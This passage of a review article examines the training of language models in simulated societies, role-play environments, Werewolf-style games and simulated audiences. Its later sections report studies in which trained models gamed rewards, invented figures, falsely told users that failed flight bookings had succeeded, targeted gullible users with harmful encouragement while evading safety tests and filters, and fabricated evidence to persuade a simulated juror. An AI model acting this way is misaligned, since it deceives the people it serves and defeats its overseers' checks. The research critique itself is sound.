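Moving from a 7B to a 13B simulator nearly doubles the computation per word but brings no consistent gain, and losses rise in every row. The 30B simulator is clearly better than either. The size of the model that writes the first answer makes little difference. With the 30B simulator, first answers from a 7B model led to a win rate of 61 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for those from a 30B model.

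A 30B model that simulates for a 7B model is effectively a teacher model. Pang and colleagues also don't specify which model writes the final answer in this experiment. If the 30B model does, the table may show little more than that a larger model writes better answers. If the 7B model does, most of the benefit must come from the summary of the scene, which would be a more interesting result. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found no such dependence on the simulator's strength in PlurPO, where an 8B simulator did about as well as some much stronger ones. This may be because accepting or vetoing an answer is easier than inventing a coherent scene.

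### One model with the same budget

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) shows why equal computation matters. It compares one model with five arrangements of several agents, giving each system the same total number of thinking tokens. In the debate arrangement, two agents answer separately and criticise each other, and another step combines the results, so each debater gets only part of the budget.

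The questions required linking several facts. The single model was the best system, or statistically indistinguishable from the best, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which is too little for useful reasoning. With 500 tokens on the MuSiQue questions, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got 38.3 per cent right alone and 32.0 per cent with debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 39.1 per cent alone and 43.5 per cent with debate, but Tran and Kiela found that Gemini's interface doesn't control thinking budgets reliably, which can make using several agents seem more beneficial than it is.

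They also offer an argument from information theory. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything that a single model can read, and $M$ the messages that agents produce from $C$. Then

$$I(Y;M)\le I(Y;C)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any that $C$ lacked. A single model that used $C$ perfectly would therefore do at least as well. Real models overlook things, especially in long or noisy texts, and Tran and Kiela expect several agents to become competitive there. They also cite earlier work in which the benefits of several agents were concentrated in weaker models and harder tasks. The models in SANDBOX and MATRIX were weak by today's standards, so their gains from interaction may not carry over.

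Unlike a factual question, a request for advice about reporting a colleague may not have a right answer. Several agents could be more useful here if they raise considerations that one model would miss, but a single model can also list the people affected and consider each in turn. Tran and Kiela tested a similar approach, a prompt that makes one model identify ambiguities and weigh interpretations before it answers. The prompt helped mainly the Gemini models. Their experiments involve no training, and comparable experiments on training data from simulated societies are hard to find.

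### The missing control

To isolate the effect of the other agents, researchers would compare two versions with the same teacher, questions, number of tokens and number of revisions. In the first, SANDBOX would run as usual, with an agent drafting an answer, receiving comments from its peers and revising it. In the second, the same model would answer the same feedback prompts about its own draft and revise it once. Both versions would use the same observer and produce equal amounts of imitation, self-critic and realignment data for the same base model.

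Because SANDBOX's peers receive identical prompts, the society and the lone agent would differ mainly in memory, with a hundred separate histories in the society and one long history for the lone agent. If the trained models performed equally well, developers could keep the revisions without the grid. The other agents would have a better chance of contributing something if the society used different models or personas.

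For MATRIX, the control would be a model that writes 12 critiques of its first answer without simulating characters or events, using as many tokens as a scene would. It would then summarise the critiques and revise its answer under the same final prompt, including the warning about bad consequences. Any remaining advantage of the scenes would have to come from playing them out.

Such a test would need far more than 200 questions. If ratings vary as much as they seem to in Liu and colleagues' study, reliably detecting a difference of 0.13 would take about 2,100 questions per model, or fewer if the analysis compares the two models question by question. An agent's early answers also shape its later ones, so a good result from a single run could be due to chance early in that run. The researchers would therefore need to run each simulation several times.

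## Training on the outcomes of role-played conversations and games

SANDBOX and MATRIX both produce a revised answer to a single question. Other researchers give a model a character and a goal, let a conversation or game run to its end, and train the model on how successful it was, as determined by a judge model or the rules of the game.

### Copying the conversations that went well

Several of these methods use SOTOPIA, a simulated environment in which two language models play characters with private goals. In one scenario, Samuel wants to persuade his friend Mia to come on a weekend trip. He can see part of her profile but not her goal. On each turn, a character can speak, gesture, take a physical action or leave. A model then scores each character on goal completion, believability, knowledge gained, effect on the relationship, material benefit, keeping secrets and following social rules.

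*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used the goal score, which runs from 0 to 10, to choose training data for Mistral-7B, a small open model. GPT-4 wrote 100 new scenarios for each round of training and scored the resulting conversations. In behaviour cloning, GPT-4 played both characters and Mistral learned to reproduce the better conversations. In self-reinforcement, Mistral played both characters and learned from the top 20 per cent of its conversations in each scenario.

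Across all 90 test scenarios, GPT-4 gave Mistral a goal score of 5.07 before training and 7.62 after both stages, the same score it gave itself. People also scored 28 conversations per model, drawn from the hardest scenarios.

| Model | GPT-4's goal score | Human goal score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
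| Behaviour cloning only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| Cloning, then self-reinforcement | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

GPT-4 rated the fully trained model almost level with its teacher, but human raters placed it about a point below. The model's gain was 1.40 points in the human ratings and 2.46 in GPT-4's. Selection probably explains part of the difference, because the top-scoring conversations include some that went well and some that GPT-4 overrated, and the model learns to imitate both. GPT-4 may also give higher scores to text in its own style, but that can't be the whole explanation, because it overrated its own conversations by only 0.64.

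The human sample is small, and the gain in goal completion falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059), but people saw clear gains in believability, relationships and rule-following. The benefit of adding self-reinforcement to cloning is more doubtful. On a larger set of 140 hard conversations, GPT-4 scored the model 5.25 with cloning alone and 5.34 with both, so nearly all of the gain came from imitating GPT-4.

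### Deciding which sentence deserves the credit

Fine-tuning on a whole conversation treats every line in it as worth copying, including the clumsy ones. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, instead scored single utterances. Once a conversation is over, GPT-4o reads all of it and rates how much each utterance contributed to the outcome, from 0 to 1. The reward for utterance $t$ is

$$r_t = G \cdot a_t$$

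where $G$ is the score for the whole conversation and $a_t$ is that rating. Suppose Samuel's conversation scores 9 for goal completion. If his offer to share the costs has a rating of 1, it earns 9 points, while a greeting with a rating of 0.2 earns 1.8. The same offer in a conversation that scored 3 would earn only 3.

Yu and colleagues repeat this for relationships and knowledge, rescale the three sets of rewards and average them. They then train a reward model to predict the average from the conversation so far, because later turns don't exist yet when the model being trained responds. They use the predicted rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning.

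The trained model did much better when GPT-4o saw the whole conversation before rating each utterance, scoring 7.81 for goal completion on hard scenarios. When GPT-4o rated each utterance without seeing the rest of the conversation, the trained model scored 6.69, no better than the 6.76 of a model that had only copied GPT-4o's conversations. Giving every utterance the full final score worked worst, with a result of 5.61.

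People again saw less improvement than the GPT-4o judge did. When the reward covered relationships and knowledge as well as goals, GPT-4o's score rose from 7.21 to 7.81, but the human score rose only from 5.80 to 5.89. The model trained with the full method scored higher than one trained with the SOTOPIA-π method, by 0.97 points when GPT-4o judged and 0.48 when people did. However, GPT-4o's scores correlated better with human scores for the new model, at 0.87 compared with 0.67. So GPT-4o's scores were a fairly good guide to which conversations had gone better, but they overstated how well the conversations had gone.

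Yu and colleagues say their gains don't come from reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task better. Their evidence is that the gains held with five judge models, five conversation partners and human raters. The human scores support a real gain, though about half the size. Agreement among the judge models is weaker evidence, since language models may overrate the same things. Yu and colleagues also argue that the method goes beyond imitation, because the trained model scored 7.17 with GPT-4o as its partner, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o itself. But the training maximised scores given by GPT-4o, so a small lead over GPT-4o on those scores doesn't prove much.

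### One model in every role

In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) let a single model play all the participants and learn from the result. In one of their scenarios, Sophia needs to sell her apples at \$2.00 a pound and Mia wants to pay \$1.50. The model writes Sophia's next line from her role and the conversation so far, and writes Mia's from her role and the same conversation. The program then adds both lines to the conversation and starts the next turn. The characters therefore speak at the same time, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.

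A conversation lasts at most five turns per character. GPT-5 then scores each character on SOTOPIA's seven criteria, and the combined score becomes that character's reward. Sophia's and Mia's rewards both update the same weights, so the model learns both to sell and to buy.

One reward at the end says little about which of several hundred words earned it. A common way to spread the credit is to train a critic, a model that forecasts the final reward at each point. The advantage of a piece of text measures how much better things went than the critic had forecast. Over a long conversation, advantages computed word by word become very noisy, so Jiang and colleagues compute them for whole turns first. In simplified form,

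$$A_k = (V_{k+1}-V_k) + 0.9\,A_{k+1}$$

where $V_k$ is the forecast at turn $k$ and $A_k$ is the turn's advantage. At the last turn, the actual reward takes the place of $V_{k+1}$ and there is no later advantage to add. The 0.9 is the decay factor from the experiments, though the paper doesn't spell out exactly how it enters the calculation.

Suppose Sophia has three turns, the forecasts before each turn are 5, 7 and 6, and the final reward is 8. Her last turn has an advantage of 8 − 6 = 2. Her second turn lowered the forecast by 1 but gets 0.9 times the advantage of the last turn, so its advantage is −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8. Her first turn raised the forecast by 2, so its advantage is 2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.72. Training would make all three turns more likely, even though the second lowered the forecast.

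The same calculation then runs over the tokens in each turn. It treats the turn's advantage as a reward given at the last token and uses the critic's forecasts to divide the credit among the words. If Sophia offers \$1.80 for a bulk order with delivery, the mention of delivery might get more credit than the words around it.

Sophia and Mia can't both get the price they want, so average scores may not rise even if the model improves. Jiang and colleagues therefore had their trained Qwen-2.5-7B hold 100 conversations with the untrained version. GPT-5 scored the trained model moderately higher on the criteria used as rewards. The lead was larger on five criteria that weren't used as rewards, especially seeking compromise. The trained model also did better than one trained with Sotopia-RL.

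Jiang and colleagues conclude that training on competing goals can teach a model to cooperate. This is plausible, since an offer of \$1.80 partly meets both characters' goals and so earns each a partial score. But a GPT-5 judge provided both the training reward and the evaluation scores, and no people rated the conversations. Given how much the judges in the two earlier studies overrated trained models, the true improvement could be considerably smaller than measured.

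### Games with hidden roles

The rules of a game can determine the outcome without a judge. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and know one another, while the villagers don't know anyone else's role. The players talk and then vote to eliminate somebody. The villagers win if they remove all the werewolves, and the werewolves win once there are at least as many of them as villagers. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen-3-4B to play all the roles, with a reward of 1 for players on the winning side and 0 for those on the losing side. A winner whom the others had eliminated early received 0.75.

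With the trained model, the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55 to 72 per cent. If the test again used 100 games, the rise is about two and a half times its standard error. Werewolves who survived to the end had concealed their identity in 59 per cent of interactions, compared with 35 per cent for those who were eliminated. They had also manipulated votes more often (43 compared with 26 per cent). These figures suggest that deception helps a werewolf survive. They can't show how much deception the training added, because they compare surviving werewolves with eliminated ones, not the model before and after training.

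The training was prone to reward hacking. Every game has a winning side, however badly everyone plays, so even nonsense can earn a reward. The models repeated the game's instructions, mixed languages and wrote in odd formats. To prevent this, Jiang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on good examples, including games by human experts. GPT-5 then checked each turn for natural language, some reasoning and a proper format, and turns that failed got no reward of their own. They also stopped training when the problems became severe. Without these measures, training easily failed. The paper's claim that social intelligence can emerge "without human supervision" therefore needs some qualification.

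Later experiments with a wider set of games also found that rewarding a model only for winning trains it poorly. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained one player while the others stayed fixed. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 and ended at 0.38. A player can argue well and still lose because its teammates vote badly, so the final result is a very noisy measure of how well that player played.

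Rewards for particular skills worked better. Rewarding Qwen2.5-7B for guessing who belonged to which team in Avalon, another game with hidden roles, raised its accuracy from about 55 to 78 per cent. In a version of Werewolf, models played the Minion, a human character who knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf does. Each model was rewarded for getting the others to vote for an innocent player of its choice. The rate at which the others voted for that player rose by 2 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model.

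Zhang and colleagues then rewarded both skills in full games and trained all the players on one side together. In six-player Werewolf, the trained side's win rate rose from about 25 per cent to nearly 100. In the nine-player version, the trained villagers won 72 to 96 per cent of games against nine different opponent models. Raters who didn't know which model they were watching gave the trained villagers 2.52 out of 5 overall, up from 1.43, which is much better but still not good. The paper describes the raters as invited people, but it also mentions a "scalable evaluator" that overlapped with one of the opponents, Qwen3.7-Plus, so a model may have supplied some of the ratings.

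### Moral rewards written by designers

The rewards described so far measure whether a character succeeded. Designers can also write a moral value directly into the reward. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) does this for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing.

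Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma2-2b, a small open model, with several rewards. The selfish reward is the player's own points, and the utilitarian reward is both players' combined points. The deontological reward, based on duty rather than results, is a penalty of 3 for defecting against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round. A mixed reward combines the player's own points with this penalty.

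Take a round in which the opponent cooperated last time.

| Model / opponent this round | Selfish | Utilitarian | Deontological | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates / cooperates | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Defects / cooperates | 4 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| Cooperates / defects | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Defects / defects | 1 | 2 | −3 | −2 |

Defecting earns one more point than cooperating under the selfish reward and two fewer under the utilitarian one, whatever the opponent does. In the mixed column, the penalty of 3 outweighs the selfish gain from defecting, so cooperating earns more. If the opponent had defected last time, the penalty would not apply and the mixed reward would equal the selfish one.

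Against an opponent that copies its partner's last move, the model trained on a selfish reward learned to defect, and the one trained on a utilitarian reward learned to cooperate. The model trained on a deontological reward almost never defected against a cooperator. Tennant and colleagues also trained a model on the selfish reward for 500 episodes and then switched it to a moral reward. It partly unlearned its selfish play, and in later tests it behaved much like the models trained only on moral rewards.

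The models were also tested on four other games, with different payoffs and new labels for the actions, to see whether their conduct carried over. The rule against defecting on cooperators carried over well. The utilitarian model did worse, because it cooperated almost regardless of the game or the opponent's last move. In one of the new games, defection produces the highest total payoff, so a model that had learned to maximise the total should have defected. The utilitarian model had apparently just learned to cooperate, which maximised the total in the game it trained on.

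The transfer is also limited. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the two original labels, the models' behaviour changed, so it depended partly on the labels themselves. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games are too similar to establish generalisation. This seems right, since all five games present two actions and a small table of points. Oddly, the training prompt asked for the action that would achieve the highest possible score in points, so a model with a moral reward had to learn to disregard part of the prompt.

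The utilitarian reward has another drawback. Against a player who always defects, cooperating yields a total of 4 and defecting a total of 2, so the reward favours a model that lets itself be exploited indefinitely. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes this risk in work on moral alignment generally.

Models can also be trained on an explicit value without reinforcement learning. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) computes the best choices for a selfish and a moral player in a version of the dilemma where one player moves first, and fine-tunes GPT-4o on those choices. With either method, anyone can read the formula and object to it, which is much harder with the values inside a judge model. The drawback is that somebody has to write down the payoffs, and a situation like a quarrel between friends has no defined payoffs.

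### Social skill is not the same as honesty

Like a good swindler, a model could score highly on persuading people, reading them and reaching its goals, yet have poor values. Wang and colleagues print a sample of training data that shows this difference between social skill and good values. Mia has told Samuel that she has commitments she can't get out of. In the reply that the model should learn, Samuel says he totally understands, then presses her by bringing up shared costs and group activities and promises that she won't regret it. This may well raise his goal score, but that score doesn't measure whether a friend should keep pressing her.

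Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading claim can help somebody get a better deal, to explain why the quality of an utterance may not match the success of the conversation. Yet their formula multiplies success by contribution, so a lie that secured the deal could receive a high reward. The relationship score might offset this if the other character discovered the lie, but an undetected lie would probably bring little penalty.

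None of the SOTOPIA studies reports how often the trained model says something false. The criterion for secrets rewards concealment, since a character loses points for revealing its own secret. Concealment needn't be dishonest, as people are entitled to some privacy, but the criterion doesn't measure honesty. One of Jiang and colleagues' new criteria rewards promises that secure cooperation now. In their example, Alex wants fried chicken tonight and promises Sam a salad bar tomorrow. The conversation ends before then, so a model that makes promises it wouldn't keep could score just as well.

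Wang and colleagues ran a small safety test in which one character wants to injure somebody. The untrained model expressed an intention to go ahead in 100 per cent of cases and the fully trained model in 44 per cent, the same as GPT-4. Models trained with only cloning or only self-reinforcement stayed at 100 per cent and used more toxic words than the untrained model. The test used one scenario and nine conversations per model, so it is only weak evidence that the full training improves conduct, and it didn't measure truthfulness.

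Zhang and colleagues came closer to assessing honesty. Their raters could see the villagers' private beliefs and had to consider whether the villagers' speech and votes matched them. However, this was only one consideration in broader ratings of play, and the raters didn't judge the werewolves' honesty. Zhang and colleagues also warn that rewarding persuasion may increase a model's influence without making what it says more truthful. Rewarding an audience's approval could do the same. In Tennant and colleagues' games, the model outputs only its choice of action, so it cannot lie. Of these studies, only theirs measures success against an explicit moral standard.

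Lying in Werewolf doesn't by itself show bad values, because all the players have agreed to a game of deception. But a model might carry the habit into conversations where nobody has agreed to be deceived, and neither study of hidden-role games tested for that. A fairly simple direct test would have the model play someone selling a used car with a failing gearbox to a buyer who asks whether the gearbox is sound. Researchers would count false answers before and after training, and vary whether the buyer could discover the fault later. If training increased lying mainly when the buyer couldn't find out, the model would have learned to avoid being caught.

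## Experiments that train models to win a simulated audience's approval

Customers usually can't check a sales pitch before choosing, so a model that learns from their choices may learn to make things up. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this with simulated customers, voters and social media users. They conclude that training a model to win over an audience also makes it more deceptive, and they named the paper after this trade-off. Some of the harm they measured is hard to dismiss, but most of it is small, and their experiment can't show that competition caused it.

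### Two messages and twenty readers

El and Zou fine-tuned two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model writes sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of candidates for Congress, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou prompted the models to write persuasively while staying faithful to the source. Each task has 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

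To sell a product such as a case for a Garmin watch, the model writes two pitches, reasoning before each one. Another model, gpt-4o-mini, then plays 20 customers, who each read both pitches, write down their thoughts and pick a pitch. The customers don't see the product description. Their personas come from a dataset of film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

In rejection fine-tuning (RFT), the model learns to reproduce the pitch that most customers chose, along with the reasoning before it. For a source text $a$ and a winning message $m_y$, the loss is

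$$L_{\mathrm{RFT}} = -\log \pi(m_y \mid a)$$

averaged over the source texts, where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives the message. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the winners. A pitch that wins by 11 votes to nine counts as much as one that wins by 20 to none, and training ignores the losing pitch.

Text feedback (TFB) also trains the model to predict what the customers thought:

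$$L_{\mathrm{TFB}} = L_{\mathrm{RFT}} - \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2)$$

Here $t_i$ is customer $i$'s comment on the two messages, and $\lambda$, the weight on the comments, is 1. For every winning pitch, the model therefore also learns to write 20 comments. Unlike a vote, a comment can show which part of a pitch worked. A customer can complain, for example, that a pitch never mentions what the case is made of. After training with text feedback, one pitch for the Garmin case praised its "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description doesn't mention silicone.

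### Small rates and large percentages

After training, each model competed with its untrained version for the audience's votes, and gpt-4o checked the messages for harm. For disinformation, it checked for any figure that wasn't in the source text, whether or not the figure was false. For populism, it checked for charged phrases such as "take back". People also labelled 20 messages for each check, and their labels mostly matched gpt-4o's, though less often for encouragement of unsafe behaviour.

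In each pair of figures below, RFT comes before TFB. All are percentages, and 50 per cent of wins would be a draw.

| Harm and model | Wins against untrained model | Harm before | Harm after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales misrepresentation, Qwen | 50.1 / 50.5 | 0.91 | 1.43 / 1.27 | +57.1 / +39.6 |
| Sales misrepresentation, Llama | 56.3 / 55.9 | 2.28 | 2.41 / 2.60 | +5.7 / +14.0 |
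| Campaign populism, Qwen | 52.4 / 53.0 | 26.69 | 30.01 / 29.87 | +12.5 / +11.9 |
| Campaign populism, Llama | 54.2 / 54.9 | 23.02 | 24.45 / 24.97 | +6.2 / +8.5 |
| Campaign disinformation, Qwen | 52.4 / 53.0 | 5.70 | 6.97 / 7.23 | +22.3 / +26.8 |
| Campaign disinformation, Llama | 54.2 / 54.9 | 5.08 | 6.41 / 6.41 | +26.2 / +26.2 |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts, Qwen | 55.4 / 57.5 | 1.60 | 1.69 / 1.86 | +5.6 / +16.3 |
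| Unsafe encouragement in posts, Llama | 52.8 / 52.4 | 0.98 | 1.24 / 1.37 | +26.5 / +39.8 |
| Disinformation in posts, Qwen | 55.4 / 57.5 | 1.66 | 3.97 / 4.79 | +139.2 / +188.6 |
| Disinformation in posts, Llama | 52.8 / 52.4 | 7.78 | 6.64 / 5.53 | −14.7 / −28.9 |

Disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of Qwen's posts, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49, which the paper reports as a 188.6 per cent increase. One post counted as disinformation said that a bombing had killed 80 people, where the article said at least 78. In Llama's posts, disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent.

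The abstract also pairs figures from different trained models. The 6.3 per cent gain in sales comes from Llama trained with RFT, while the 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama trained with text feedback. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures all come from the same model.

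### Did the contest cause the harm?

Qwen's sales pitches are an awkward case for El and Zou because RFT increased misrepresentation by 57 per cent with almost no gain in success: the trained model won only 50.1 per cent of its contests. The rise in misrepresentation may be due to chance, since it amounts to about five more pitches in 1,024. The paper's standard deviations don't rule this out, because they come from repeating gpt-4o's check three times and mainly measure how consistent gpt-4o was.

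A second set of experiments gives a better idea of how much these rates vary by chance. It used the same tasks but described the audience by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. The untrained models had not learned from either audience, so their posts should contain added figures equally often in both sets. But the rate for untrained Qwen was 1.66 per cent in one set and 2.70 in the other, and for untrained Llama it was 7.78 and 5.86. Llama's improvement after training is hardly larger than the gap between its two untrained rates, while Qwen's rise to 4.79 per cent is clearly larger than the gap between its own.

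With the demographic audience, the trained models again won more contests, and populist language again rose for both models and both methods. Disinformation in campaign messages didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Populist language is therefore the most consistent effect, though it is also the one people are least likely to agree is harmful. El and Zou acknowledge that it can reflect genuine public feeling.

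The audience's choice between two messages can't easily explain the large increase in Qwen's posts. Suppose a share $p$ of the untrained model's posts contain an added figure, and such a post always beats one without. A winning post then lacks an added figure only if both candidates lacked one, so the share of winners with an added figure is

$$1-(1-p)^2 = 2p - p^2$$

A model that imitated the winners perfectly could at most double its rate, but Qwen's rate more than doubled with RFT and nearly tripled with text feedback. Either the true starting rate was higher, as the 2.70 per cent suggests, or the training did more than teach the model to imitate the winners. It may also have made the model more inclined to cite figures in general.

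The invented figures also cannot explain most of Qwen's gain in win rate. After text feedback, the share of its posts containing one rose by about 3 percentage points. If each of those extra posts won a contest it otherwise had an even chance of winning, the win rate would rise by about 1.6 points, but it rose by 7.5. So the invented figures seem to be mostly a by-product of whatever made the posts more appealing, though they are still a problem for anyone who reads the posts.

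El and Zou do not report the obvious control, which is to pick one message from each pair at random, train on it in the same way, and run the same checks. If Qwen's misrepresentation still rose to about 1.4 per cent, the cause would be fine-tuning itself rather than the customers' choices. El and Zou could also have counted the harmful messages among the winners and losers in the training data, which would have shown directly whether the audience favoured harmful messages.

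Instead, they cite a strong positive correlation between success and harm in eight of ten combinations of model and harm. But each correlation is calculated from at most three points, the untrained model and its two trained versions. If both trained versions score higher than the untrained one on both measures, a high correlation is almost guaranteed.

In the one check with people, El and Zou showed 49 pairs of pitches to participants, 38 of whom passed the attention tests. The participants chose the pitch by Llama with text feedback in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, which is very close to the 55.9 per cent in the simulation. El and Zou treat the 925 choices as independent, which gives a lead of 3.8 standard errors. But about 19 people judged each pair, and even a correlation of 0.1 between choices about the same pair would reduce the lead to about 2.3 standard errors. The result is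 still good evidence that the appeal carries over to people, though the close match in size may be luck. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) summarises a review of over 100 simulation studies, which found that simulations predict the direction of effects much more reliably than their size.

The human check also provides little evidence about deception. At a rate of 2.6 per cent, 49 of the trained model's pitches would contain only one or two misrepresentations, so people evidently liked something else about them.

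### Manipulation learned from simulated thumbs-ups

An earlier experiment, in which the researchers made the simulated users easy to exploit, produced much more extreme behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe it in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, as the assistant. Another language model played the users and rated each conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the assistant on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated assistant, and repeated the cycle.

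In one setting, a user asks the assistant to book a flight, and the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to react badly to being told of an error. After training, the assistant claimed the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users who wanted to go back to drugs or commit a theft approved when the assistant encouraged them, and it learned to do so. These changes appeared within a few cycles.

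Williams and colleagues then made only 2 per cent of the users in the therapy setting exploitable. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or overdependent, and the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else proper advice. A developer who looked at average behaviour would probably miss this. On standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the assistant did not differ from the untrained model.

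The safeguards also worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety data made little difference to the therapy behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. The researchers then tried having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to catch.

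The users were all simulated, and the researchers wrote the users' weaknesses into the prompts. The experiment therefore shows what training on this kind of feedback does to a model, but not how common such feedback is. The researchers concede that the simulation is unrealistic in the setting where users ask whether to try something harmful, because those users always enjoy the harmful choice. The 2 per cent result partly answers this objection, since it requires only a small minority of users to be exploitable.

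### Persuading a simulated juror

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to persuade a simulated juror who, like El and Zou's customers, has no instructions to reward bad conduct. The cases are historical criminal trials from London's Old Bailey. A small model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, plays the prosecutor and may use only a fixed list of evidence. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plays the juror and reports its probability of conviction after each of three arguments. The prosecutor's reward is the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

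Qwen3-8B raised a stubborn juror's probability, which starts at 10 per cent, by 37 points before training and by 86 points after 100 training steps. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Fabrication also increased in two settings outside the training, a house sale and nutrition advice.

This experiment comes closer to showing that the audience is responsible. The model fabricated evidence in 73 per cent of trials after training with a neutral juror, and in nearly all trials after training with a stubborn one. Wei and colleagues also examined 8,800 sets of arguments, allowing for differences between cases, models and prompts. Misrepresentation, fabrication and pressure on the juror's beliefs were among the strategies most closely associated with a higher final probability. Logical argument was also associated with a higher probability. The reward doesn't distinguish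 between honest and deceptive strategies, so training can favour whichever is easier to find.

A model trained as the prosecutor might write "I urge you to update your belief", which seems better suited to a model that reports a number than to a human juror. One model played the juror and labelled the strategies, so any blind spots it has affect both the reward and the measurement.

Wei and colleagues reduced the reward by 0.3 for each kind of misconduct found in a trial. A prosecutor can gain at most 0.9 with the stubborn juror, so three kinds of misconduct cancel even a perfect result. Misconduct fell by more than half, but models trained with the penalty were much less persuasive than those trained without it. Training the models to recognise fabricated claims made them nearly perfect at spotting them but barely changed their conduct.

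A simulated audience can also reward tactics that don't work on people. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulated and real customers at the same points in sales conversations. After a push to close the deal, 18.9 per cent of real customers resisted, compared with 10.7 per cent of simulated ones. After a pitch, 45.3 per cent of real customers kept considering the purchase, compared with 75.2 per cent of simulated ones. A model trained on the simulated customers would learn to push harder than works on real ones, whether or not it was honest.

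### Showing the judge what happened next

If the trouble is that a judge approves of an answer before anyone knows how it turned out, one remedy is to delay the judgement. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate what happens after the user acts on the answer, then ask the judge for a rating. In simplified form, they compare two quantities:

$$V_{\text{before}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\left[U(s)\right] \qquad V_{\text{after}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\left[U(s)\right]$$

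Here $s$ is a possible state of the world, such as which television has 8K resolution, and $U(s)$ is how well off the customer is in that state. The customer's beliefs after the conversation are $b$, and the simulator's are $P$. An assistant can raise $V_{\text{before}}$ by making the customer too optimistic, but this can't raise $V_{\text{after}}$ if the simulator works out the result without relying on the assistant's claims.

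In the main experiment, a shop assistant knows the features of three products and a customer has to ask about them. Llama-3.1-70B plays the customer and compares the service in two shops. It gives ordinary feedback after the conversation and the choice of product. For hindsight feedback, it also learns whether the product has the feature the customer needs before judging. The true benefit to the customer is 0 if they buy nothing and −1 if the product lacks the feature. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest product with the feature divided by the price paid. If the customer needs 8K and two televisions have it, at \$1,438 and \$1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

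After reinforcement learning on ordinary feedback, a Llama-2-7B assistant got a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average true benefit to customers was −0.71. Given the scoring rule, at least 71 per cent of customers must have bought something that lacked what they needed. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but the true benefit was higher, at 0.18. Customers are less pleased when the assistant truthfully tells them that no television has 8K.

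Liang and colleagues then tested 200 people, each with one shopping task and an assistant based on Llama-3-8B.

| Human results | Ordinary feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64 per cent | 23 per cent |

Before they learned the outcome, people were about equally happy with both assistants, so a developer couldn't have used their immediate ratings to tell which one was misleading them. This experiment provides much stronger evidence than the human check in *Moloch's Bargain*, because it measured what the advice did for people. But it used only ten scenarios, and the participants were shopping for features they had been told to want.

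The simulator doesn't need much more information than the assistant has. When the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model simulated the outcomes, the true benefit was 0.12, not far below the 0.18 with the larger model. But the simulated world consists of a short table of features, so whether a television has 8K has a definite answer, unlike whether someone should leave a job.

The simulator also has to predict what the user will do. In a separate test, the simulated customers' actions matched people's 95 per cent of the time, and they preferred the same shop as the human majority in all ten scenarios. This is encouraging, but a simulator with a true agreement rate of 75 per cent would match the majority in all ten about one time in 18.

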